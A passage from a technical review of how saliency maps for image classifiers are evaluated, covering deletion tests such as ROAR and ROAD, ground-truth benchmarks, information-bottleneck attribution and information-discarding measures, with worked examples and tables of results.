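The plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black reference, and guided backpropagation, all common methods, did no better than the random ranking at any level of deletion, and often did worse. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, didn't help either. Two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

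Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining adds with an artificial dataset of 16 variables, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy held until all 12 useless variables were gone.

But the map describes the original network, while ROAR tests a retrained one. In the earlier example, pixel B always equals pixel A, and the original network uses only A. A correct map ranks A first. When A is removed, the retrained network learns to use B, so accuracy does not fall and the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy is removed. That helps only if the map ranks both copies highly, but a map of what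 the network uses should not rank B highly. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the dataset, which can differ from what the original network relied on.

### The class in the outline of the hole

A retrained network can also learn to read the answer from the shape of the mask, the kind of code that Jethani and colleagues found. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that this affects ROAR. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, ROAR deletes the object when the map is good, but the position of the hole still gives the answer. The retrained network stays accurate, so the good map gets a bad score.

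Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity, in which x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last term can cancel I(C; M), but only if the altered image does not reveal the mask. A fixed replacement colour makes the mask easy to recover, so the last term is close to zero and the mask's information about the class still affects the test.

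To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, without any pixel values, from the small images of CIFAR-10. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This may also explain why some methods did worse than random in ROAR, because masks from gradients may trace the object, while random masks contain no information about the class.

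Their remedy is to fill in the missing pixels so that the removed region is hard to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the exact averages.

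Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods under different versions of the test and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no agreement:

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
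| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference to the ranking, ROAD (Remove and Debias) leaves it out. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

This is a large gain in consistency, but the versions that agree all use the same fill, so they could share its errors. Neighbour averages are also a simple conditional fill, so Janzing and colleagues' objection to such fills applies to ROAD as well.

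### Smooth maps and compact holes

ROAR and ROAD both favor some map shapes over others. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random deletion. When they removed 90% of each image as scattered pixels, the retrained network reached 61.95% accuracy. When they removed the same share as a single rectangle, it reached 5.33%. Neither deletion depends on the network, but by ROAR's standard the rectangle looks like an excellent explanation.

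Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several methods before running the tests. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that blurring a map cannot add information about the network, so they conclude that a better score doesn't prove that a map is more informative.

The theorem is correct, but the blurring experiment is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. Like blurring, averaging noisy measurements adds no information, yet it often gives a better estimate. A gradient map may scatter high values around the right region, and blurring could improve its ranking of pixels by averaging out that noise. The random rectangles are more convincing evidence because they contain no underlying signal to recover.

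This bias matters for optimised masks, which are smooth by design. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues. Extremal perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when that method's maps were smoothed too. A good ROAR score for an optimised mask may therefore come partly from deleting one compact region, wherever that region is.

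### Four ways to mask a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then ran the deletion test on 116 test scans, deleting patches in four ways: replacing them with a value far below the normal range ("black"), replacing them with a value far above it ("white"), replacing them with the lowest value in the scan, and blocking attention to them.

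These are deletion scores, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better:

| Method | Black | White | Lowest value | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

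Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. (The table omits a fifth method, GMAR, because the paper gives two different sets of scores for it with blocked attention.)

No method was clearly better than a random ranking with black patches, but the best two were far better than random with blocked attention. This is probably because a few black patches were enough to make the network give nearly the same answer for every scan. If its three probabilities no longer depend on the scan, their average over the classes is exactly one third, and all the scores in the black column are close to that.

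In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM led with every fill, and the differences between the two were well within the margins of error. The choice of fill had the most effect on how clearly the test separated good maps from random ones. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test removes patches.

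The choice of class had a larger effect on the ranking. Some methods explain one class, while others use attention alone and give the same map for every class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. With blocked attention, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475. A map of attention in the last layer scored 0.407, so Grad-CAM ranked above it before averaging and below it afterward.

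They list patch size as another choice that can change the result but don't test it. The bird photographs suggest it could matter a great deal. The network also classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold for stronger classifiers.

### Images with a planted answer

A test can avoid deletion if someone already knows which pixels the network relies on. Labels drawn by people mark where the object is, but a network may recognise a boat by the water or, in Petsiuk and colleagues' example, a car by the road. A high score for localisation or in the pointing game is therefore evidence of a map's faithfulness only if the network relies on the objects alone.

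In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) reduced this uncertainty by using computer-generated images. Each image shows three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface and comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 of these questions, a single object determines the answer. The background carries no information, and the other objects are distractors. A network trained on similar images answered 98.2% of these single-object questions correctly.

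Each map received two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the right object. If the object covers n pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's n highest-ranked pixels that lie on it. Layer-wise relevance propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71, SmoothGrad 0.60 and guided backpropagation 0.58. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods, although it did well on the breast scans.

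The reference image still affected the results, even though the test deletes nothing. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its reference and only 0.27 with black. Arras and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of reference is crucial. But the average colour of these images is close to the grey of the background, where a correct map should be empty. Integrated gradients assigns little importance to pixels that are close to its reference, which may explain part of the better score.

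The test also assumes that the network uses only the object in question. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered from the object alone, and the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. This makes the assumption reasonable for simple questions, though a network may still need other objects to find the right one. They also chose the best settings for each method on the benchmark, which nobody can do when explaining an ordinary photograph. They left out methods that optimise a mask, so the results do not show how well those methods would do.

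### Maps from a network with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the random-weights test that Trędowicz and colleagues later used on SEAMS. The test needs neither deletion nor a known answer. They randomise the weights, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the whole network, and compute the map again. For example, the gradient map of a linear function is its weights, so new weights give a new map. If the map barely changes, the method cannot be showing what the network has learned. In a related test, they retrain the network on shuffled labels.

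*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed a test by Adebayo and colleagues because their maps hardly depended on the network's weights.

Whether a saliency method passes the test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how the new weights are drawn. Passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, because the map could change completely with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels both times.

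### Testing a map that preserves a feature

The deletion tests above all measure class probabilities or accuracy. A mask that preserves a feature is meant to keep a layer's activations near their original values, so a test has to measure those activations in the original network. ROAR cannot do this because it retrains the network, which would produce different features. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the most important pixels and retraining, which resembles the preservation game, but this barely distinguished between methods.

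One suitable measure is the feature distance for a fill r, divided by the typical distance between different photographs:

D_r(m) = ‖F(x·m + r·(1 − m)) − F(x)‖² / average of ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖² over other photographs x′

A value of 0 means the feature has not changed, and a value of 1 means it has changed as much as it would if another photograph replaced the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged their reconstructions on a similar scale.

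The number should be compared with those for other masks. Song and colleagues' rectangles show that randomly scattered pixels are not a fair comparison, so the controls should have the same area and shape as the mask, for instance the same mask moved elsewhere in the image. The test should also include fills that the search did not use. Suppose a mask found with blur has a D of 0.2 with blur, while the moved copies average 0.5 (these numbers are invented). If the mask and its copies all have a D of about 0.7 with grey and with noise, the search has found pixels that preserve the feature only alongside blur. If the mask's D stays well below that of its copies with every fill, the kept pixels themselves are the more likely reason for the low D.

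Even then, the test shows only that the pixels the mask keeps are sufficient to preserve the channel's response. To test whether they are necessary, a researcher would delete them instead, with the same controls and fills. A researcher could also build a channel that responds only to a known pattern, place the pattern in ordinary photographs, and check whether a mask that preserves the channel's response keeps the pattern. The right pixels are known in this case, so no fill is needed to judge whether the search found them.

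## Can the removed information be counted in bits?

Most of the masking methods described so far measure a deletion by its area, which is a poor measure of how much information is lost. Random noise allows an estimate of that loss. Mixing noise into a number leaves some uncertainty about its original value, and a formula can set an upper limit on how much information about that value remains. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit to make saliency maps in units of bits, a method called information bottleneck attribution (IBA).

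### Mixing a feature with noise

IBA leaves the photograph intact and adds the noise at an intermediate layer. For each activation R, the next layer receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The noise ε follows a normal distribution with the mean μ and variance σ² that this activation has across many images. A weight of 1 passes the activation unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with noise. The method has four steps:

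1. Estimate the mean and variance of every activation in the layer from a set of images.
2. Start with every λ at about 0.993, so that the feature passes almost unchanged.
3. Run the rest of the network on ten copies of the feature with different noise, and adjust the weights to reduce −log P_c + β·L_I. P_c is the probability of the class, L_I is the limit on the information that passes, and β is its price. Repeat this ten times.
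4. At each location, add up the limit over all channels, and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the photograph.

Schulz and colleagues also smooth the weights between neighbouring locations. Without smoothing, the weights formed a grid pattern, because later layers that move in steps of two skip some positions.

### The limit for one activation

Suppose the activation has the value r, which lies u = (r − μ)/σ standard deviations from its mean. The mixture then follows a normal distribution with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and variance (1 − λ)²σ². Pure noise has mean μ and variance σ². The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions has an exact formula, which here gives

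KL = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²u² − 1]

Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts the result to bits:

| Mixing weight λ | Activation at its mean (u = 0) | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9933 | 6.50 | 7.21 | 9.35 |

The value grows without limit as λ approaches 1, since an exact continuous number takes infinitely many bits to write down. An activation at its mean still counts for 0.46 bits at λ = 0.5, so IBA does not automatically ignore average values the way integrated gradients ignores pixels of the reference colour.

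The average of this divergence over images is an upper limit on the mutual information because

I(R; Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

Q is the distribution of pure noise. P(Z), the true distribution of the mixture over all images, is too hard to compute. The last term is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the estimate too high.

The limit can be substantially higher than the actual information. If R is normally distributed and λ is always 0.5, the mixture carries exactly 0.5 bits, but the limit averages 0.64 because the mixture has only half the variance of pure noise. Redundancy between channels adds to the excess. If two channels always have the same value, the formula gives 1.28 bits for the pair, but their two mixtures together carry only 0.79.

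### What do zero bits guarantee?

Schulz and colleagues claim that regions with zero bits are not necessary for the prediction. This follows from the method, since the later layers receive only noise from those regions and the network still predicts the class. They acknowledge that the network may use the same regions when there is no noise. In the beagle example, IBA could replace either dog with noise, so giving a region zero bits means the same as leaving it outside a sufficient mask.

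The guarantee also applies only to locations in the layer, not to the pixels beneath them. Each activation depends on a window of the photograph, so information about a pixel can pass through a neighbouring location even if the location above that pixel has zero bits.

The main tests used ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For the degradation score, Schulz and colleagues replaced tiles of 14 by 14 pixels with a constant, once from the most relevant tile down and once from the least relevant tile up, and measured the area between the two curves. The box score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the object's box, where n is the number of pixels in the box. Higher is better for both:

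| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, fitted to each image | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, weights from a trained network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

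IBA fitted to each image beat the best competitor on the box score by 0.152 on both networks. On the degradation test, it scored about the same as Guided Grad-CAM. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings to maximise the degradation score but used recommended settings for the other methods, so a small lead for IBA on that test is weak evidence that it is better. They did not compare IBA with optimised masks.

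One of their checks raises doubts about the bit counts. ResNet-50 originally classified 76.0% of the test images correctly, but this rose to 98.4% with noise fitted to each image and its correct label. Schulz and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of evidence against the correct class. But when a trained network chose the mixing weights without seeing the label, accuracy was only 66.0%, at a similar limit per activation (0.079, compared with 0.098). Poorly predicted weights may explain some of that gap. The rest suggests that fitting the noise to the correct label can steer the network towards that label. For an image that the network got wrong, the map shows information that could produce the correct label, so it cannot explain the mistake.

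The limit is also too high to prevent such steering. The layer has about 400,000 activations, so even 0.098 bits per activation adds up to tens of thousands of bits, while identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits.

Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models and images. Their paper lists a limit of 2.5 per activation at the start of the search, but the published formula gives an average of 5.0 before conversion to bits. Anyone comparing values between studies should therefore check that the software computes the same quantity.

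### Moving the noise to the photograph

Adding noise to the photograph itself would give a value for each pixel without enlarging a coarse map, but the limit becomes less accurate in earlier layers. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* illustrates this with VGG16 and a photograph of a broom. When noise was added closer to the first layer, the map spread out and less of it lay on the broom. A limit that is too high makes the penalty for passing information too high as well, so the search discards evidence needed to identify the class.

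The paper's method, InputIBA, avoids applying the original limit directly to pixels:

1. It runs ordinary IBA at a deep layer, which produces a partly noisy feature.
2. It searches for a mask λ_G and noise for the photograph that produce the same distribution of activations at that layer. A second network learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the search adjusts the mask until they are hard to distinguish.
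3. It fits a final mask Λ to preserve the class, with the result of step 2 as the reference for the information penalty.

The second step is close to a feature-preserving mask, except that the target is the noisy feature from step 1 and not the original one. (Strict information discarding, which Ma and colleagues propose, also adds noise to the input, but it limits how far the feature may move.)

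For a pixel u standard deviations from its mean, the new penalty is

ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + u²Λ²(1 − λ_G)²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½

With λ_G = 0, this is the earlier formula. With λ_G = 1, it is zero for every Λ below 1, so a pixel that step 2 kept completely can pass without adding to the count. The reference distribution now depends on the pixel's own value, and the formula no longer gives an upper limit on the information that passes. The published map shows the mask Λ, which is not measured in bits.

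InputIBA produces sharper maps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the paper measured how much of each map lay inside the object's box at a range of thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476, extremal perturbations 0.421 and ordinary IBA 0.356. InputIBA took 24 seconds per photograph.

### The smallest set that keeps the output steady

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, also use noise, but they count the pixels that must stay free of it. They keep a set S of pixels, draw all the others at random, and measure the expected change in the class score Φ:

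D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

Here y is the image with the random pixels. For a permitted change ε, the rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest adequate set:

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

The name comes from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how short a description can be for a given amount of error.

The two-pixel feature h = x₁ − x₂ shows how this works. For the image (0.9, 0.5), the expected change depends on which pixels stay fixed and on the range of the random brightnesses:

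| Pixels kept | D, noise from 0 to 1 | D, noise from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0.042 | 0.082 |
| x₂ only | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| Neither | 0.163 | 0.083 |

If the permitted change is 0.05, one pixel is enough in either case. With the wider noise that pixel is x₁, and with the brighter noise it is x₂.

Finding the smallest set exactly is extremely hard in the worst case. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied networks whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. They asked whether some set of at most k inputs preserves the output with probability at least δ when the other inputs are random. For ½ ≤ δ < 1, this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. There are many possible sets to search, and checking even one exactly means counting over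 exponentially many settings of the other inputs.

Sampling makes it manageable to check a set of inputs if borderline probabilities don't matter, but finding a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for d inputs and any α above 0. Keeping every input already guarantees a factor of d, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than not searching. These results cover the worst case over all such networks, and a particular trained network may be easier. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem is easier for decision trees, where it is in NP.

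Macdonald and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Like the 2017 masks, their mask is soft and found by gradient descent, so pixels can be partly noise and the search may miss the smallest set. They also approximate the average over random inputs by treating the activations at each layer as normally distributed, calculating their mean and variance, and passing these on to the next layer. They either ignore correlations between activations or keep a simplified version of them.

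They tested the method on 50 images each from MNIST and STL-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For a handwritten six, it highlighted the area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. They also compared it with other methods using an insertion test that starts from random pixels. On MNIST, the expected change fell fastest with their method. On STL-10, this was true only while few pixels had returned, and other methods did better later. The test closely matches the method's objective, so the result mainly shows that the approximations work reasonably well for small sets of pixels.

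The same scheme can preserve a feature. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) allows any measure of change in the output, including the squared distance between two vectors. If the output is an intermediate layer, using the squared distance gives the feature distance averaged over random fills.

### Is noise a neutral replacement?

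The two-pixel table shows that changing the noise changes which pixel matters. IBA also allows different choices of noise. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), summarizing the method in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, write that the noise's mean and variance "can be arbitrarily specified". For the activation with u = 1 and λ = 0.5, doubling the noise's standard deviation lowers the limit from 0.64 bits to 0.50. Matching the noise to the layer's usual mean and variance is a sensible convention, but those values depend on the images used to estimate them.

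Matched noise can also be out-of-distribution for the later layers. Schulz and colleagues justify the normal distribution on the grounds that convolution outputs are typically normally distributed. However, each block in ResNet-50 ends by setting negative values to zero, so its output is never negative, while normal noise often is. The noise is also independent at every position and channel, although neighbouring activations usually vary together. Kolek and colleagues class noise, constants and blur as out-of-distribution and suggest an inpainter instead, but that would bring back the objections to conditional fills.

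Recent work has changed the noise but has not made it neutral. Much of it builds on *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), which adapted IBA to CLIP and similar models. Zhu and colleagues criticise this approach because its maps vary between runs, depend strongly on β and cannot show evidence against a match. They instead multiply the whole feature by a single λ and let the noise variance shrink to zero. This removes the randomness, but the removed information can no longer be counted in bits, because without noise R can be recovered exactly from λR for any known λ above zero. The replacement value is also a fixed zero again.

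In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) address image–text pairs that do not match. The usual objective still rewards a map that connects the two, which they call a forced explanation. The accuracy gain in Schulz and colleagues' test may have a similar cause, since that search also had to support a given label whether or not the network had predicted it. In TIB, a small trained network predicts how unreliable each pair is and scales the noise accordingly. The same mask value can then represent different amounts of noise in different images, which makes comparisons in bits harder.

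*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead builds the bottleneck into a vision transformer during training, at the points where attention passes information between tokens. This makes unfamiliar input less of a concern, as with the networks that Jain and colleagues retrained on images with holes, but the maps don't explain an existing classifier.

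## How does such saliency differ from a measure of representation capacity?

Ma and colleagues consider their second objection to deletion methods more important than the one about replacement values. They argue that pixel saliency does not give a general measure of representation capacity, meaning how much information a layer or network carries about its inputs. A mask shows where the evidence lies in one image, whereas a measure of capacity has to give each layer a number that can be compared across layers and networks.

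Ma, Zhang and colleagues first raised both objections in 2019 and published a revised version of their paper in 2022 as *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*. The revision keeps the first objection in almost the same words and adds that deletion methods don't allow fair comparisons between layers. Both versions describe Fong and Vedaldi's method, like that of Du and colleagues, as deleting pixels while keeping an intermediate feature unchanged. That description is accurate only for the first stage of Du and colleagues' method. Fong and Vedaldi's masks act on a class score, and the 2019 paper elsewhere lists their method among those that explain the network's output. The distinction matters because a change of scale inside the network can alter a mask that preserves a feature but not one that preserves a class score.

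### A change of scale can reverse the map

The two-pixel feature h = x₁ − x₂ shows the problem. The objective of Du and colleagues adds the squared change in the feature to λ times the average mask value. Take the image (0.9, 0.5), a black fill, masks that either keep or delete each pixel, and λ = 1:

| Pixels kept | Cost for h | Cost for 4h |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| x₁ only | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
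| x₂ only | 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31 | 12.96 + 0.5 = 13.46 |
| Neither | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 | 2.56 + 0 = 2.56 |

The optimal mask for h deletes both pixels, so the map is blank, while the optimal mask for 4h keeps both. Yet h and 4h contain exactly the same information, and the next layer can undo the factor of 4 by dividing its weights by 4. The network's output then stays the same, so a mask for a class score would not change.

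A difference in scale alone is easy to correct. Dividing by the squared length of the original feature, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, would cancel the factor of 4.

A more basic difficulty is that two features can have the same map but carry different amounts of information. With a grey fill, the mask that keeps only x₁ leaves the image (0.9, 0.5) unchanged, so it perfectly preserves both h and a feature that copies both pixels, (x₁, x₂). If each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability across all images, the copy carries 2 bits about the image. The difference h is then −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and carries only 1.5 bits.

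The second objection is therefore correct, but it limits how people can read the maps without showing a fault in them. Fong and Vedaldi, like Du and colleagues, designed their maps to locate evidence in an image, which does not require comparing the capacity of layers.

### Noise in place of a fill

Ma and colleagues' alternative is strict information discarding (SID), which measures how much noise the pixels can take before a layer's feature moves too far. It adds independent random noise to every pixel:

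x′_i = x_i + σ_i δ_i

Each δ_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ_i sets the strength of the noise at pixel i. The noise at one pixel has an entropy of

H_i = log σ_i + ½ log(2πe)

and SID is the sum of H_i over all pixels. The method looks for the noise strengths that make this sum as large as possible while the feature moves by a set amount on average:

maximise Σ H_i, subject to E‖F(x′) − F(x)‖² = α δ_F²

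The quantity δ_F² is the average squared change in the feature when every pixel receives noise with the same small variance τ. It adjusts the limit to the scale of the layer. The 2019 experiments used τ = 0.01 and α = 1.5, so the squared change could be up to 1.5 times its average under this noise. In practice, gradient descent minimises the squared change divided by δ_F², minus λ times the entropy, and the user adjusts λ until the feature changes by the right amount.

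A high H_i means that the pixel can vary a lot while the feature barely changes. Information bottleneck attribution also uses noise, but it adds it at the layer and measures the effect on the output. SID covers the part of the network between the photograph and the layer.

For h, the noise causes an average squared change of σ₁² + σ₂². Standard noise gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the limit is 0.03. Total entropy is highest when the pixels share the limit equally, which gives each a noise variance of 0.015. For 4h, the standard change is 0.32 and the limit is 0.48. The average squared change is 16(σ₁² + σ₂²), so each pixel again gets a variance of 0.015. The factor of 4 cancels, and the calculation doesn't require a fill colour. Each pixel has an entropy of −0.98 bits, which can be negative because the noise is continuous.

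In the 2022 version, Ma and colleagues renamed the measure computational information discarding (CID) and changed the limit. They define the standard change per unit of noise variance, as the noise approaches zero, and multiply it by β = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Each pixel in the example then gets a variance of 0.00015, a hundredth of the earlier value, and its entropy is 3.3 bits lower, so values computed with the two published formulas are not comparable. (The two settings would agree if the 0.01 in the 2019 paper was meant as a standard deviation, since 1.5 × 0.01² = 0.00015.) The rest of this section uses the name SID for both.

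### For small noise, SID is a gradient measure

Ma and colleagues assume that the feature responds almost linearly within the permitted range. Under that assumption, SID has a simple formula. Let J_i be the gradient of the feature for pixel i, that is, the list of derivatives of every activation with respect to that pixel. Because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the average squared change is

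E‖F(x′) − F(x)‖² ≈ Σ σ_i² ‖J_i‖²

Call the limit ε and the number of pixels n. To maximise Σ log σ_i under this limit, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier μ and sets the derivative for each σ_i to zero:

1/σ_i = 2μ σ_i ‖J_i‖²

The product σ_i²‖J_i‖² is therefore the same for every pixel. Since the n products add up to ε, each equals ε/n, and

σ_i² = ε / (n‖J_i‖²)

The entropy of a pixel is then a constant minus log ‖J_i‖, so an SID map is a gradient map on a logarithmic scale with the sign reversed. It differs from the map of Simonyan and colleagues mainly in using a whole feature instead of a class score.

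Because SID tests only small changes, it doesn't need a replacement value, but it also shares the main weakness of gradient maps. For a linear feature such as h, the map is the same for every image.

The total over all pixels is also revealing. The limit itself depends on the gradients, because ε = ατ Σ‖J_i‖². Substituting this gives

SID = n·c + (n/2) · [log(average of ‖J_i‖²) − average of log ‖J_i‖²]

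where c = ½ log(2πe·ατ) depends only on the chosen settings. The bracket is zero when the feature is equally sensitive to every pixel, and positive otherwise. So for small noise, the total SID of a layer measures how unevenly its sensitivity is spread over the pixels. It does not measure how much of the image could be recovered from the layer.

Four simple features show the difference. The last column again assumes independent pixels that are black or white with equal probability:

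| Feature | ‖J₁‖², ‖J₂‖² | SID in bits | Information about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 1, 1 | −1.96 | 2 bits |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1, 1 | −1.96 | 1.5 bits |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1, 1 | −1.96 | 1.5 bits |
| (3x₁, x₂) | 9, 1 | −1.23 | 2 bits |

SID gives the same value to a full copy of the image and to two features that lose part of it. It gives a higher value, which indicates more discarding, to a feature that loses nothing and only enlarges one pixel's value.

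In an appendix to the 2022 version, Ma and colleagues discuss a case like the last row. They concede that the method is sensitive to the size of each activation and that halving the weights of half the filters in a layer would discard no information in theory. The same problem arises with invertible networks, whose input can always be recovered exactly from their activations. They reply that they define discarding by how much a pixel contributes numerically to the feature or the output. This definition is coherent, but it describes influence, and a pixel's influence can fall while all the information about it remains.

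### Can the feature rebuild the image?

Their other measure, reconstruction uncertainty (RU), comes closer to asking what information remains. It requires a second network, the decoder g, trained to rebuild a photograph from the layer's feature. The decoder receives the features of noisy copies of the image, and the error at each pixel gives

Ĥ_i = ½ log E[(x_i − g(F(x′))_i)²] + ½ log(2πe)

The noise strengths are again those that make the total as large as possible within the limit on the feature.

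Ma and colleagues give two examples in which SID and RU differ. In the first, a photograph shows a white wall, and the network gives one of the wall's pixels a weight of zero. No amount of noise at that pixel changes the feature, so the pixel's SID is infinite, but its RU is low because the decoder can infer the pixel from its neighbours. In the second, the feature is the sum of all pixels, so every pixel affects it but none can be rebuilt from it.

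RU can therefore distinguish features that SID cannot, though not reliably from a single image. With the 2019 settings and the image (0.9, 0.5), the sum is 1.4. If both pixels have the same distribution, the decoder's best estimate is 0.7 for each. The average squared error, including noise, is 0.0475, compared with 0.015 for a feature that copies both pixels. For the image (0.7, 0.7), the same estimate is correct, so the error for the sum is only 0.0075, and the sum appears to hold more of the image than the copy does. Averaging over many images would reduce this problem.

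RU also depends on the decoder because a decoder, like an inpainter, learns what photographs usually look like and can supply content that the feature lacks. Ma and colleagues used a decoder with six residual blocks for all networks and report that one with eight gave similar maps. This suggests that the exact depth matters little, but both decoders would have learned the same regularities from the training images. In VGG-16, edges were easier to rebuild than textures and colours.

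### Layers and networks compared

To test whether their measures are independent of scale, Ma and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained to classify bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 dataset. They divided the weights and biases of one convolutional layer by 4 and multiplied the weights of the next layer by 4. The output stays the same only if the next layer's bias is left unchanged, as the 2019 paper specifies. The 2022 version also multiplies that bias by 4, which would change the output and is probably a misprint.

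The change did not affect SID or RU, but it altered the size of the values in the comparison maps, which came from the gradient, Grad-CAM and its forerunner CAM. The result for SID follows directly from dividing by δ_F², so it confirms the calculation but does not show whether SID measures capacity. The result for Grad-CAM is unexpected. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by their gradients, which grow fourfold when the activations shrink to a quarter, so the product should not change.

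In a ResNet, SID rose steadily from block to block, and deeper networks usually had higher SID and RU than shallower ones. Ma and colleagues illustrated this idea in their conference slides with percentages, such as a layer that uses 60% of the information in the object's pixels and 35% of that in the background. SID cannot give such shares because it has no fixed maximum and can be negative, so the percentages can only be illustrative.

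Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether SID reflects capacity:

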